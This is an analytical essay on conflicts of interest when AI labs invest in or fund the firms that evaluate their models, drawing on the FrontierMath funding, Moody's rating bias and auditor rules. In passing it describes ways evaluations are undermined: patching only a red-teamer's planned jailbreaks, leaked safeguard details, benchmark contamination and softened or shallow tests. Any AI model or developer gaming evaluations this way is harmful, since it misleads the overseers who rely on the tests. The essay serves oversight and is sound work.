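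Knowing how a tester scores a model can be almost as useful as seeing the test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. If its maker knows the tester will measure only the share of true cases it catches, the maker can make it flag more items. The classifier then catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, which the tester doesn't measure.

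Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software used steering wheel position, speed and other signs to detect official tests, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. The researchers suggest that Volkswagen could not have done this so precisely if it had known less about the test. An AI lab would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is happening and controls the model throughout.

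Attack methods are most sensitive before a test. A lab that knows which jailbreaks a red-teaming firm plans to use can block those without fixing the underlying weakness. After the test, the lab needs the details to fix the problem, but outsiders could misuse them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that leaked information about a model's safeguards could help people bypass them.

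Evaluators often have good reason to let a lab check a draft report for factual mistakes. But if the lab learns of a damaging finding as a shareholder, it can prepare a rebuttal or release a fix before the evaluator is ready to publish. Some findings could also move share prices now that Anthropic is a listed company, so anyone who saw them early might profit by trading.

Evaluators that work for several labs hold secrets from each of them. Charnock and colleagues note that such an evaluator could unintentionally pass what it knows about one company's systems to another. OpenAI, for example, has to trust Goodfire not to share what it learns about OpenAI's models with its backer Anthropic. Scale AI's customers reportedly worried about a similar leak after Meta invested in the company.

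Even a client list can reveal something about the clients. When OpenAI turned to Goodfire after its security breaches in 2026, a competitor that knew only that the two were talking might have guessed that OpenAI had a problem.

The usual investor rights are more likely to reveal a startup's client list than its test questions. A startup can hardly explain its expected revenue to its board without mentioning its main customers, but it has no reason to put test questions in a budget. Draft findings fall somewhere in between, because a board might discuss a report that could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a major client.

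### How test questions leak without shares

A lab can obtain an evaluator's test questions without owning a stake in the evaluator. Outside evaluators commonly access a lab's private models through an interface that the lab runs on its own servers, so they have to send each question to the lab, which could keep a copy. They don't send the correct answers, but the lab's staff could work out many of them.

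Some labs offer to store none of the data that certain customers send to their models. Bucknall and colleagues write that it is unclear whether evaluators get this arrangement or could check that the lab was keeping to it. The creators of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, dealt with the problem by making a "semi-private" set of questions for testing companies' models. They tested OpenAI's o3 on that set and kept a fully private one off the labs' servers. Technical protections might eventually let testers hide their questions from the lab, but none were ready when Bucknall and colleagues were writing.

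If Goodfire tested Claude through Anthropic's interface, it would expose its questions to Anthropic whether or not Anthropic owned shares in Goodfire.

A funding contract can give a lab access to even more, as OpenAI's contract with the research group Epoch AI did. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and it had access to most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

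Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without mentioning there that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the arrangement. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email. Many did not know that an AI company would receive their work. An Epoch employee replied to the post that the lack of openness was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

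He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders would find it hard to check and companies often train on test material without noticing. Others pointed out that a lab can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. If OpenAI tried many experimental models on FrontierMath and kept developing the ones that did best, later scores could overstate how well its models handle new problems.

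As a check, Epoch withheld some FrontierMath solutions from OpenAI. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in the benchmark's main section but had solutions to only 237. The model solved 52 per cent of those 237 and 42 per cent of the other 53, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. With so few solutions withheld, a gap of up to about 15 percentage points could be due to chance.

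In the hardest section, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI could not see, solving 55 per cent of those 20 problems and 25 per cent of the 28 OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* had reported a similar pattern for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 10 of the 20 and 5 of the 28. A model that had memorised the answers should have done better on the problems its maker could see. The two groups may not be equally difficult, so these results don't rule out a small advantage, but they make large-scale training on the solutions unlikely.

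Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* benchmark page now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. It also reports that a major update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Secrecy may have made those errors harder to find, since few outsiders could check the questions.

OpenAI obtained the problems as a paying customer, not as a shareholder. Under the model investment contract, a small investor would have no right to see an evaluator's questions and answers. In this respect, commissioning a test can compromise the test more than holding a minority stake in the evaluator would.

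### When two companies share an investor

Information can also pass between companies through a venture firm that has invested in both. *Exposed* (Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues, 2015) looked for signs of this among American startups that made devices for minimally invasive surgery. It examined every relationship they had with their venture investors over 22 years, and measured innovation by patents and new products. Startups with many links to competitors through shared investors were significantly less innovative than startups with none.

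The researchers' explanation is that a venture firm learns about a startup's technology and passes the information to a competitor it expects to be more successful. Founders tend to tell investors a lot, and venture firms are reluctant to sign confidentiality agreements before they invest. According to a University of Washington summary, the risk to a startup is greater when its investor has committed more money to the competitor. It is also greater when the startup was the investor's first in the industry, because the firm can use what it learns there to help later investments.

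Pahnke and colleagues measured innovation rather than leaks, so other explanations are possible. In a later paper on the same kind of investor, Leccese points out that a venture firm may give one startup more of its resources at another's expense. The favoured startup could then get ahead without learning any secrets. Leccese also cites a lawsuit that Alarm.com brought against the investment firm ABS Capital Partners after ABS invested in one of Alarm.com's direct competitors. Alarm.com alleged that ABS had misused confidential information.

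A startup that signs the NVCA template's standard wording accepts that a venture fund may invest in its competitors and help them, even if the startup suffers as a result. The fund must still keep the startup's information confidential, and any director it appoints still owes duties to the startup. All the venture firms that Pahnke and colleagues interviewed agreed that some firms backed competing startups, but all denied doing it themselves.

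Menlo has far more money in Anthropic than in Goodfire, which by the study's reasoning would make Goodfire the more likely source of a leak. But Menlo seems to have backed Anthropic first, which may make Anthropic the more likely source instead. Unlike two makers of surgical devices, Anthropic and Goodfire mostly sell different things. Anthropic would probably benefit most from information about Goodfire's work for OpenAI or any plan to assess Claude, and a Menlo director would see that information if it appeared in Goodfire's board papers.

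## Can a shareholder sway what a tester finds or publishes?

A lab that hears early about a damaging finding still needs influence over the tester to change it. Owning shares can provide that influence, but a startup also depends on labs for business, access to models and perhaps an eventual acquisition. So some of the pressure on a lab-backed tester would remain even if the lab sold its stake.

### How the pressure could work

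Shareholders don't vote on research reports, but preferred shareholders usually vote as a group on a few major steps, such as selling the company, changing its charter or creating a new class of shares. An investor with enough votes to block a funding round could refuse to approve it unless the founders dropped a study. Anthropic reportedly supplied 2 per cent of the money in Goodfire's Series A, so it would have about one in 50 of the votes from that round's shares, far too few for a veto.

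A director has more regular influence. The board approves the budget, sets the chief executive's pay and can dismiss the chief executive. One director out of five can't do any of this alone, but founders listen to someone who votes on their jobs. An investor with less than 1 per cent would rarely get a board seat.

A lab's possible future spending can matter more than the shares it already owns. OpenAI was not a known shareholder of Goodfire when it explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, four times its February 2026 valuation. If Goodfire's owners think OpenAI might return, each percentage point added to the chance of a $5 billion sale is worth about $37.5 million to them, or 1 per cent of the $3.75 billion gain over that valuation. This need not make Goodfire lenient, because OpenAI became interested while trying to understand its security breaches and might pay more for a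 team that found uncomfortable answers.

A small backer can also hurt a startup by not investing again. New investors assume that existing shareholders know the company well, and they may wonder why a famous one sat out the round. A lab's absence could worry them more than a venture firm's, because the lab can judge the research. Still, Goodfire raised $150 million in its Series B, probably without Anthropic. Red Queen Bio would be more exposed if OpenAI, which led its first round, declined to join the next.

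Friendship and shared staff can influence a tester without anyone making a threat. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and frontier lab employees. The two groups often share friends, professional networks and views about which AI risks matter. According to the paper, experts' biases can affect which evidence they notice and pursue, even without conscious intent. An investment may bring people together more often, but many of these ties predate it. Goodfire's Nick Cammarata worked with Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah years before Anthropic bought shares in Goodfire.

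A shareholder's influence is probably hardest to detect in the startup's choice of questions. A tester can avoid an embarrassing result by never running the experiment that would produce it. Nobody has to lie, and no earlier draft exists for an employee to leak. The tester's choice of method can also help it avoid such a result. According to Brundage and colleagues, the criteria for passing or failing an evaluation are often implicit. A red-teaming firm could search for jailbreaks for a week instead of a month and truthfully report that it found none.

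A lab can apply much of this pressure without owning a stake in the tester. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who can access their models, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften critical conclusions to protect their access to future models.

The table compares what a lab could do with a small stake and with none. Declining to invest in the next funding round is the only method that requires shares but works with very few.

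| Means of influence | With less than 1 per cent | With no shares |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and vetoes | No, unless a contract grants a special veto | No |
| A board seat | Rarely | Rarely |
| Hope of more money or a purchase | Yes | Yes |
| Staying out of the next round | Yes, if outsiders know about the backer | No |
| Friendship and shared staff | Yes | Yes |
| The startup's choice of questions | Yes | Yes |
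| Withdrawing access or contracts | Yes | Yes |

### When softening a report pays

Suppose a startup could soften a report in return for a favour worth $3 million, such as a better chance of new investment. If outsiders found out, it would lose $40 million of future business. Both numbers are invented. In purely financial terms, softening pays if the favour is worth more than the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss:

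$3 million > chance of exposure × $40 million

The startup breaks even on publishing a softer version when the chance of exposure is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is $2 million and the startup comes out $1 million ahead. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is $4 million and the startup would do better to publish the harsh version.

A startup with less to lose is easier to tempt. If exposure would cost it $10 million, softening a finding pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 30 per cent, but if exposure would cost $400 million, the chance has to be below 0.75 per cent. Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, so a $40 million loss would be only 3.2 per cent of its value, and a real scandal would probably cost it more.

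The favour includes only benefits that depend on the report. If the lab would have invested anyway, the startup gains nothing by being lenient. Many founders would refuse any offer, so the calculation shows when they would be tempted, not whether they would give in.

The lab's motive to sway a tester comes from its model business. A report that lowered Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion by 0.1 per cent would cost its shareholders $965 million, about 219 times the middle estimate of its Goodfire stake's value. The stake therefore gives Anthropic almost no reason to protect Goodfire's reputation.

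A lab facing a $965 million loss could afford the $3 million favour more than 300 times over. The risk of getting caught is a better deterrent than the cost. If being caught pressuring a tester would cost Anthropic 1 per cent of its value, or $9.65 billion, the pressure would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery was below 10 per cent. That 1 per cent is invented too, and a single evaluation might not change a lab's value by even 0.1 per cent. A softened report also leaves the flaw in the model, where users or attackers may find it later.

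### What happened at Moody's

The closest evidence on whether owners influence a tester comes from credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's, one of the two largest agencies, went public in October 2000. From 2001 to 2010, its largest shareholder was Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, with an average stake of 16.4 per cent. The asset manager Davis Selected Advisors was second, with 6.9 per cent.

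*Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than its competitors did to companies in which Berkshire and Davis had important investments. An earlier version, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), details the method and results.

The researchers collected 9,550 new bonds that 972 companies issued between 2001 and 2010, all rated by both Moody's and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P). They classed 927 bonds as related to Moody's. A bond qualified if its issuer had made up at least 0.25 per cent of Berkshire's or Davis's portfolio in each of the previous four quarters and that shareholder had owned at least 5 per cent of Moody's for three years.

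They then subtracted one agency's rating from the other's for each bond. A recession or a heavy debt load should lower both agencies' ratings, so the subtraction removes most of its effect. They also adjusted for issuer characteristics such as size, debt and profit margin.

Moody's rated the related bonds 0.467 notches higher relative to S&P (a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+). The advantage was 0.73 notches for the 10% of companies in which Berkshire and Davis held the largest percentage stakes. S&P had not been unusually harsh on these bonds, and the researchers found a similar bias when they compared Moody's with Fitch, the third-largest agency.

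Moody's was also slower to downgrade bonds related to its shareholders. The researchers found 398 cases in which Moody's and S&P made the same downgrade within a year of each other. Relative to S&P, Moody's took 71 days longer when the bond was related to its shareholders.

The extra half notch saved the companies money. A bond that Moody's rated one notch higher than S&P did paid about 0.26 percentage points less interest, so an extra 0.467 notches saved roughly $400,000 a year on an average bond of $325 million.

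### Other explanations for the higher ratings

Berkshire and Davis may simply have chosen safer companies. To test this, the researchers looked at companies in which they had important holdings both before and after Moody's listing. Moody's did not favour these companies before 2000, when Berkshire and Davis had no stake in it, but did afterwards.

The researchers found no evidence that Moody's rated these companies higher because it had learned something reassuring about them through their shared owners. They estimated each company's chance of default from its debts and the market value of its assets, and found no sign that the favoured companies were safer. If Moody's knew more about related companies, its rating changes should also have had a larger effect on the price of their credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, but they did not.

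Neither test is conclusive. The swap data covered 1,703 rating changes, but only about 34 were by Moody's on related companies, too few to detect a modest difference. The researchers could not use actual defaults because no new related bond defaulted within two years.

Some of Berkshire's companies may instead have received high ratings because the fees they paid made them valuable customers. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (2014), found that Moody's became more lenient after its listing, especially towards clients that posed a greater conflict of interest. But Moody's showed no significant favour to the important holdings of its shorter-term large shareholders, which presumably also included valuable customers. The ratings advantage also grew with the percentage of a company that Berkshire and Davis owned, which fits owner influence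 better than customer influence.

Moody's disputed the findings, saying that its ratings committees follow published methods and that ownership of its shares has no bearing on their decisions (Alloway, 2014, *Moody’s in new conflict of interest claim*). *Study Accuses Moody's Of Ratings Bias Toward Corporate Owners* (Fisher, 2014) reports that the company had also objected to the researchers' 2014 paper, arguing that the bias disappeared if one compared companies instead of individual bonds. That objection could apply here too, because a company that issues 30 bonds counts 30 times, and Berkshire and Davis had only about 62 important holdings between them in an average quarter. The researchers allowed for repeated issuers when they calculated their margins of error, but companies with many bonds still had more weight in the average.

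Shivaram Rajgopal, one of the researchers, told Fisher that they had found "a lot of statistical smoke" but could not show whether anyone at Moody's was consciously biased. Berkshire would not have needed to ask for anything. Its main holdings were public, and companies had good reason to mention them when meeting Moody's. Former employees testified to the official inquiry into the financial crisis that, after the listing, compliant analysts were more likely to get promotions and bonuses. An analyst with those incentives might have tried to please a large shareholder unprompted.

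### Later studies

*Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* retested the Berkshire result with a different method. It used a combination of comparable companies to estimate how the ratings of Berkshire's companies would have developed without the connection to Moody's. By 2005, the actual ratings had risen nearly two notches above this estimate, and the gap then gradually faded.

This supports the original finding that Moody's was lenient, but the size of the bias remains uncertain because two notches is about four times the earlier estimate. The bias faded even though Berkshire owned at least 12.1 per cent of Moody's throughout the decade, so a large stake was evidently not enough to sustain it in full.

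Evidence that the problem extends beyond Moody's is mixed. Goldman Sachs was briefly a large, stable shareholder of S&P's parent company, and in their 2017 article Kedia and colleagues reported what they described as weak evidence that S&P favoured companies in Goldman's portfolio.

A stronger parallel comes from ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, studied KLD, an agency that issues these ratings. Companies that shared a large owner with KLD tended to receive higher scores. When a change in KLD's ownership created such a link, KLD raised the company's score while other agencies left theirs unchanged. Linked companies whose scores were initially high later performed worse.

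The bias was greater when the shared owner held a larger stake in the agency, according to a University of Hong Kong summary of the study. The researchers also found modest evidence that companies learned about KLD's scoring through their shared owner, particularly the parts that mattered least to real performance. But Tang and colleagues studied only one agency over a fairly short period, and they did not claim to have proved which mechanism caused the bias.

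An owner can also influence ratings because it wants business from the companies being rated. Moody's and S&P both bought agencies that score companies' environmental and social records. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) found that these agencies' scores were biased upwards for their new owners' clients. The higher scores helped those clients sell more green bonds. The owners had full control of the agencies, so the result applies more readily to a lab that buys a whole testing firm than to one that buys 1 per cent.

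### How far this applies to AI

Menlo's position is closer to Berkshire's than Anthropic's is, because Menlo owns part of both Goodfire and Anthropic, just as Berkshire owned part of both Moody's and the companies that Moody's rated. The stakes may also be similar in size. Berkshire owned an average of 16.4 per cent of Moody's, and Menlo's Series A shares in Goodfire amount to at most about 17.6 per cent. If Goodfire published an assessment of Claude, the Moody's study would give more reason to worry about Menlo's stake in Goodfire than about Anthropic's.

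The nearest equivalent to a lab that owns part of its tester is Moody's rating of Berkshire, its largest shareholder. *Buffett & Berkshire* (McIntyre, 2009) reported that Moody's cut Berkshire two notches in April 2009, from its highest rating, Aaa, to Aa2. Berkshire evidently could not prevent a public downgrade. But this is a single case during a financial crisis, and Berkshire was already on watch for a possible downgrade elsewhere, so a top rating from Moody's would have stood out.

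Kedia and colleagues' study of Moody's provides little evidence about very small stakes because it did not test owners with less than 5 per cent. It found no significant bias towards the holdings of larger owners who had held their stakes for less than three years. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire, probably under half a per cent, is far below the study's 5 per cent threshold. Meta's non-voting 49 per cent of Scale AI is much larger than Berkshire's share of Moody's.

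Credit ratings are also much easier to check than AI evaluations. Several agencies rate the same bond on similar scales, credit default swap prices provide another measure of risk, and the borrower eventually repays or defaults. Even with thousands of ratings, researchers needed years to find a bias of half a notch, and they still cannot prove what caused it.

AI evaluations often have no such later check. If a tester concludes that a model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon, and no attack follows, the tester may have been right or nobody may have tried. Other testers may get different results because they used another version of the model or other prompts. Brundage and colleagues add that the worst behavior found in an evaluation is only a lower limit on how badly a model might behave. It would therefore be hard to tell whether a tester missed something on purpose or ran out of time.

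Kedia and colleagues suspected that bias would be worse for complicated financial products, which are harder to judge and often have a rating from only one agency. Many unreleased AI models are also hard to judge and assessed by only one tester. The Moody's result may therefore understate how much a large, long-term owner could influence an AI tester, though it provides no evidence about an owner with a tiny stake.

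Some AI tests are easier to check. If a firm reports that a model resists jailbreaks, thousands of people can try to jailbreak it after release. They would probably expose a lenient result before long, provided the firm had described its test clearly enough for others to tell whether the result was mistaken or the model had changed since the test.

### When reputation keeps a tester honest

Rating agencies answer accusations of bias by saying that their business depends on investors believing them, so they would be foolish to risk their reputations for one client or shareholder. This argument is at least as strong for a young AI tester, which has few assets besides its staff and its credibility. Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor's reputation rests almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its assessments.

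Concern for its reputation restrains a tester only if people can discover a bad assessment. In the earlier example, a $40 million loss deters the startup only if the chance of exposure is above 7.5 per cent. The chance may be much higher than that for a tester that works on a released model with published methods, and much lower for one that works on an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement.

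The people who rely on the assessment also have to notice the conflict and act on it. Kedia and colleagues found that a higher Moody's rating lowered interest on related bonds as much as on other bonds, so bond investors apparently were not discounting the ratings for bias.

Specialists may notice a conflict of interest that other people miss. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2026) studied loans that become more expensive when an agency downgrades the borrower. Agencies were slower to downgrade these borrowers, especially their most profitable clients. The banks that made the loans priced in the conflict and more often sold the loans where it was greater. Later buyers priced it in less. Similarly, an AI lab may know which testers are lenient while a hospital or government agency that reads their reports does not.

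A tester's reputation also has to matter most among the people its reports are meant to protect. Labs currently choose and pay for many of their own assessments. Kalkar and colleagues point out that this gives evaluators a reason to be lenient, since leniency can win repeat business. A firm known for lenient reports might lose regulators' trust but gain labs as customers. The supposed $40 million loss could then be much smaller, or even a profit.

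More competition may not solve this. Kedia and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that ratings from Moody's and S&P became less reliable as Fitch gained market share. If a lab can choose among many testers, honest ones may lose work to lenient ones. Competition helps when readers choose the tester, or when a second tester can examine the same model without the lab's permission.

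Legal requirements can weaken the incentive too. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued that rating agencies prospered partly because regulations required banks, insurers and funds to use their ratings, whether or not the ratings were informative. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Auditors that can rely on the steady demand this law creates will have less to fear from a damaged reputation, unless someone also checks their work.

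Among the firms linked to labs, Gray Swan seems more likely than most to be kept honest by concern for its reputation. Several competing labs use it, so it would risk losing other customers by favouring one, and outsiders can attack many of the same models after release. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is harder for outsiders to judge, because its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

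## What do the rules on auditors, rating agencies and AI evaluators say about ownership?

The rule that best fits a lab that owns shares in its tester comes from financial auditing. Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X lists ties that make an accountant unfit to audit a company that files accounts with the SEC (2021). Under paragraph (c)(1)(iv)(A), an accountant is not independent when the client "has, or has agreed to acquire, any direct investment in the accounting firm". Stocks, bonds, notes and options all count. When the client's officers or directors own shares, the accountant is disqualified only if they own "more than 5% of the equity securities of the accounting firm".

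This rule bars Anthropic, as a listed company, from owning any part of the accounting firm that audits its books, but no US federal law yet stops it from owning part of a company that tests its models. If an equivalent rule covered model tests, Anthropic's stake of roughly 0.4 per cent in Goodfire would stop that company from auditing Claude, and so would a single share. Disclosing the stake or giving up the votes would not change that.

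The words "has agreed to acquire" mean that the ban applies once a deal is signed, before any shares change hands. If OpenAI had signed a deal to buy Goodfire in 2026, Goodfire would have lost its independence from OpenAI that day. Exploratory talks would not trigger this ban, but they might fail the SEC's general test. Under that test, an accountant is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the accountant could not judge impartially. The SEC presents its specific bans as examples of the test, not as a complete list.

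The SEC's general test for auditor independence covers the appearance of bias as well as actual bias. When the SEC amended the rule in 2020, it said that investors who doubt an auditor's independence will have less confidence in the audited accounts. Outsiders care who owns an AI tester for much the same reason.

### How other ties would fare under the auditor rule

Red Queen Bio would fail the auditor rule because OpenAI invested in it, however many shares Sam Altman and Nicole Seligman were to receive. If OpenAI sold its stake, the 5 per cent limit for officers and directors would matter. The SEC's wording is unclear on whether Altman's and Seligman's holdings should be added together, but they could fail the general test either way.

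Gray Swan would fail too, even though OpenAI is not known to own any of it. Another part of Rule 2-01 disqualifies an accounting firm if one of its partners, shareholders or professional employees sits on the client's board or a similar governing body. Under an equivalent rule, Gray Swan could not audit OpenAI until Zico Kolter left either Gray Swan or the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, even if he recused himself from particular decisions.

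Such rules are harder to apply to the labs' venture funds. When an accountant invests in a client through an intermediary, the SEC treats the investment as direct if the accountant supervises or takes part in the intermediary's investment decisions, or if the intermediary is not a diversified fund and has at least 20 per cent of its investments in the client. Under a similar test for labs that invest in evaluators, the second OpenAI Startup Fund's shares would count as OpenAI's own if OpenAI is the fund's only investor and has a say in its choices. But OpenAI put no money into the first fund, and Anthropic put none into the Anthology Fund. A rule about investments might not cover either fund, even if the lab helped choose the startups or could read their board papers.

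The specific bans probably wouldn't cover Menlo Ventures either. The SEC treats some affiliates of a client as part of the client, but an investor normally counts only if it controls the client or has significant influence over it, and Menlo appears to have neither. Whether having an investor with over $20 billion in Anthropic makes Goodfire look less impartial about Claude could be considered only under the general test.

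Rule 2-01 also bans the accounting firm, the staff covered by the rule and their immediate families from directly owning any shares in the client. The SEC makes exceptions for shares acquired unintentionally. For example, someone who inherits a client's shares has up to 30 days to sell them. It makes no such exception for a client that owns part of the accounting firm.

### Thresholds for rating agencies

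Rating agencies face the same conflict but have looser rules. In the European Union, Regulation 1060/2009, tightened in 2013, sets two thresholds for a company that owns part of the agency rating it. If the company holds at least 5 per cent of the agency's capital or votes, the agency must disclose that when it publishes the rating. At 10 per cent, the agency may not issue a new rating of the company, and if it has already published one, it must disclose the conflict immediately and consider whether to revise or withdraw the rating.

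The regulation uses the same percentages for an investor that owns part of both the agency and the rated company. The agency must disclose this if the investor has at least 5 per cent of each, and may not issue a rating if the investor has at least 10 per cent of each. With some exceptions for diversified funds, an investor that owns 5 per cent of one rating agency may not own 5 per cent of another. This rule protects competition between agencies as much as the honesty of ratings.

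In the United States, SEC Rule 17g-5 divides conflicts of interest into those a credit rating agency may manage and those it must avoid. An agency may not rate a company that controls it, or one whose securities the agency or the responsible analyst directly owns. It also may not issue a rating requested by a client that supplied 10 per cent or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. The rule sets no percentage limit on a rated company's minority stake in the agency. If such a stake creates a material conflict, the agency must disclose that type of conflict and adopt procedures to manage it.

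Anthropic's 0.4 per cent stake in Goodfire would be far too small to trigger the EU thresholds, and the American rule would hardly treat it as control. The two rules could treat Meta's 49 per cent stake in Scale AI differently. The EU rule would bar Scale from rating Meta, because the limit applies to either capital or votes. Under the American rule, Scale could argue that non-voting shares gave Meta no control. Meta's critics could reply that Scale's founder had gone to work for Meta and reportedly kept his seat on Scale's board.

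OpenAI's percentage of Red Queen Bio is not public, but it could easily be close to the EU limit. If the startup sold a fifth of its equity in its seed round, a common figure, and OpenAI supplied half the money, OpenAI would own 10 per cent. If OpenAI supplied a quarter, it would own 5 per cent, enough to require disclosure but not to trigger a ban.

The EU thresholds can miss a conflict when an investor owns part of both a rating agency and a company it rates, because they measure the investor's share of the rated company, not how much that holding matters to the investor. Menlo's 1.5 per cent of Anthropic falls below both thresholds, yet it is worth far more than Menlo's entire stake in Goodfire. The Moody's study avoided this problem by selecting companies according to their weight in a large shareholder's portfolio. A rule for AI testers would need a similar measure to catch Menlo's conflict.

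### Why auditors face a ban and rating agencies don't

The difference probably has more to do with who can own these firms than with how much harm a biased opinion does. Accounting firms traditionally belong to their partners and can turn away unwanted investors. A company can also buy an audit without buying shares in the auditor, so a complete ban burdens neither side much.

Moody's and S&P's parent company are publicly traded, so anyone can buy their shares. Banks and insurers need ratings for their own bonds and also invest in thousands of companies, perhaps including a rating agency. If a single share were enough to disqualify an agency from rating a shareholder, a company could escape an unwelcome rating by buying a share in the agency. Three agencies dominate the market, so losing one would also seriously reduce investors' choice. A threshold avoids these problems by ignoring small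 stakes.

Like accounting firms, AI safety startups are usually private, so their founders can refuse a lab's money, and a lab cannot disqualify an unfriendly tester by buying its shares on an exchange. This removes one of the best arguments for an ownership threshold. But as with rating agencies, there are few qualified testers, and unlike accounting firms, some of them need venture capital to pay for research and computing.

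The choice between a ban and a percentage threshold matters even for a stake as small as Anthropic's 0.4 per cent of Goodfire. A ban would have deprived Goodfire of little except Anthropic's name and perhaps its advice. If regulators thought that loss too great, they could set a 5 per cent threshold, but this would allow the stake without requiring Goodfire to mention it in a report on Claude. A better compromise for such a small market would require disclosure of every direct stake and use percentages only to decide when a test must stop.

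### AEF-1 allows for small stakes

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is voluntary and sets different limits for the people who test a model and for the organisations that employ them. Its first version was updated on 4 December 2025.

According to the summary by Kalkar and colleagues, people should not take part in evaluating a company if they directly own shares in it or if an immediate family member owns shares. The limit on the evaluator's own shareholders is the ban on control that Bak-Coleman described. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

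A lab with a 0.4 per cent stake and no special contract rights does not control a startup. Goodfire could therefore evaluate Claude without breaking the ban on control, as long as it disclosed Anthropic's stake. Goodfire's work at OpenAI also calls for disclosure of the stake, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI.

Under the two limits, an evaluator whose husband owns $1,000 of Anthropic shares should not evaluate Claude, but a company in which Anthropic owns shares worth about $4.4 million may. This has some logic, because a harsh report would directly threaten the value of the husband's shares but not of Anthropic's stake in the tester. But it is odd that a person with no realistic power over the result faces a stricter rule than a lab that might use its position as a shareholder to influence the startup.

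Control is also hard to judge from the outside. A lab could own 49 per cent of an evaluator without voting rights, or 1 per cent with a contractual veto over its next funding round. SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluator that helped develop AEF-1, refers in its policy to "organizational or financial control", a phrase that could also describe a lab that supplies most of an evaluator's income.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators who work inside labs should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts, and avoid "significant commercial ties" to the developers they assess. The paper cites the SEC's auditor rules as an example of how to define harmful relationships, but a limit on "significant" ties is closer to the rules for rating agencies. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would probably meet this standard, but OpenAI's investment in Red Queen Bio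 probably would not, because OpenAI led the startup's first funding round.

### What Brundage and colleagues want from auditors

The most detailed proposal for auditing frontier labs, by Brundage and colleagues, appeared in January 2026. It divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an outsider can be in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What an audit can provide | Rough cost | Feasible now? |
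|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice; conclusions mainly concern a particular system and rely heavily on what the lab provides | $300,000 to $600,000 | Yes |
| 2 | More private information, less reliance on the lab's word, and a wider view of the company's risks | $1 million or more | A near-term goal |
| 3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust, across systems and company processes | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult |
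| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the lab | Several million dollars a year | No |

The researchers recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 for the most advanced developers. They say the costs are very uncertain.

Independence matters at every level, but for different reasons. At level 1, an auditor who wants to please a lab can accept its account of facts that nobody else can check. At level 4, the auditor should have enough access to find out if the lab's account is false, but a lenient auditor might still choose not to look. More access therefore makes independence more valuable.

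Brundage and colleagues say individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but would apply this rule strictly only to lead auditors. A recent lab employee could still work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor. The researchers admit that a lead auditor could then act as a front for a subcontractor who had a conflict of interest and did the real work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

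They also warn audit firms not to depend too much on one client. Other professions often set the threshold for concern at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. A firm that charged a lab $1 million for a level 2 audit would need total annual fees of $10 million to stay at 10 per cent, or about $6.7 million to stay at 15 per cent. Few young evaluators are that large. The researchers suspect that AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier labs, although work for other AI companies would help a firm stay below it.

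Brundage and colleagues also call for progress, by the end of 2026, on payment models that avoid direct financial dependence on the audited company. Such a model would weaken a lab's power as a customer but leave its power as a shareholder unchanged.

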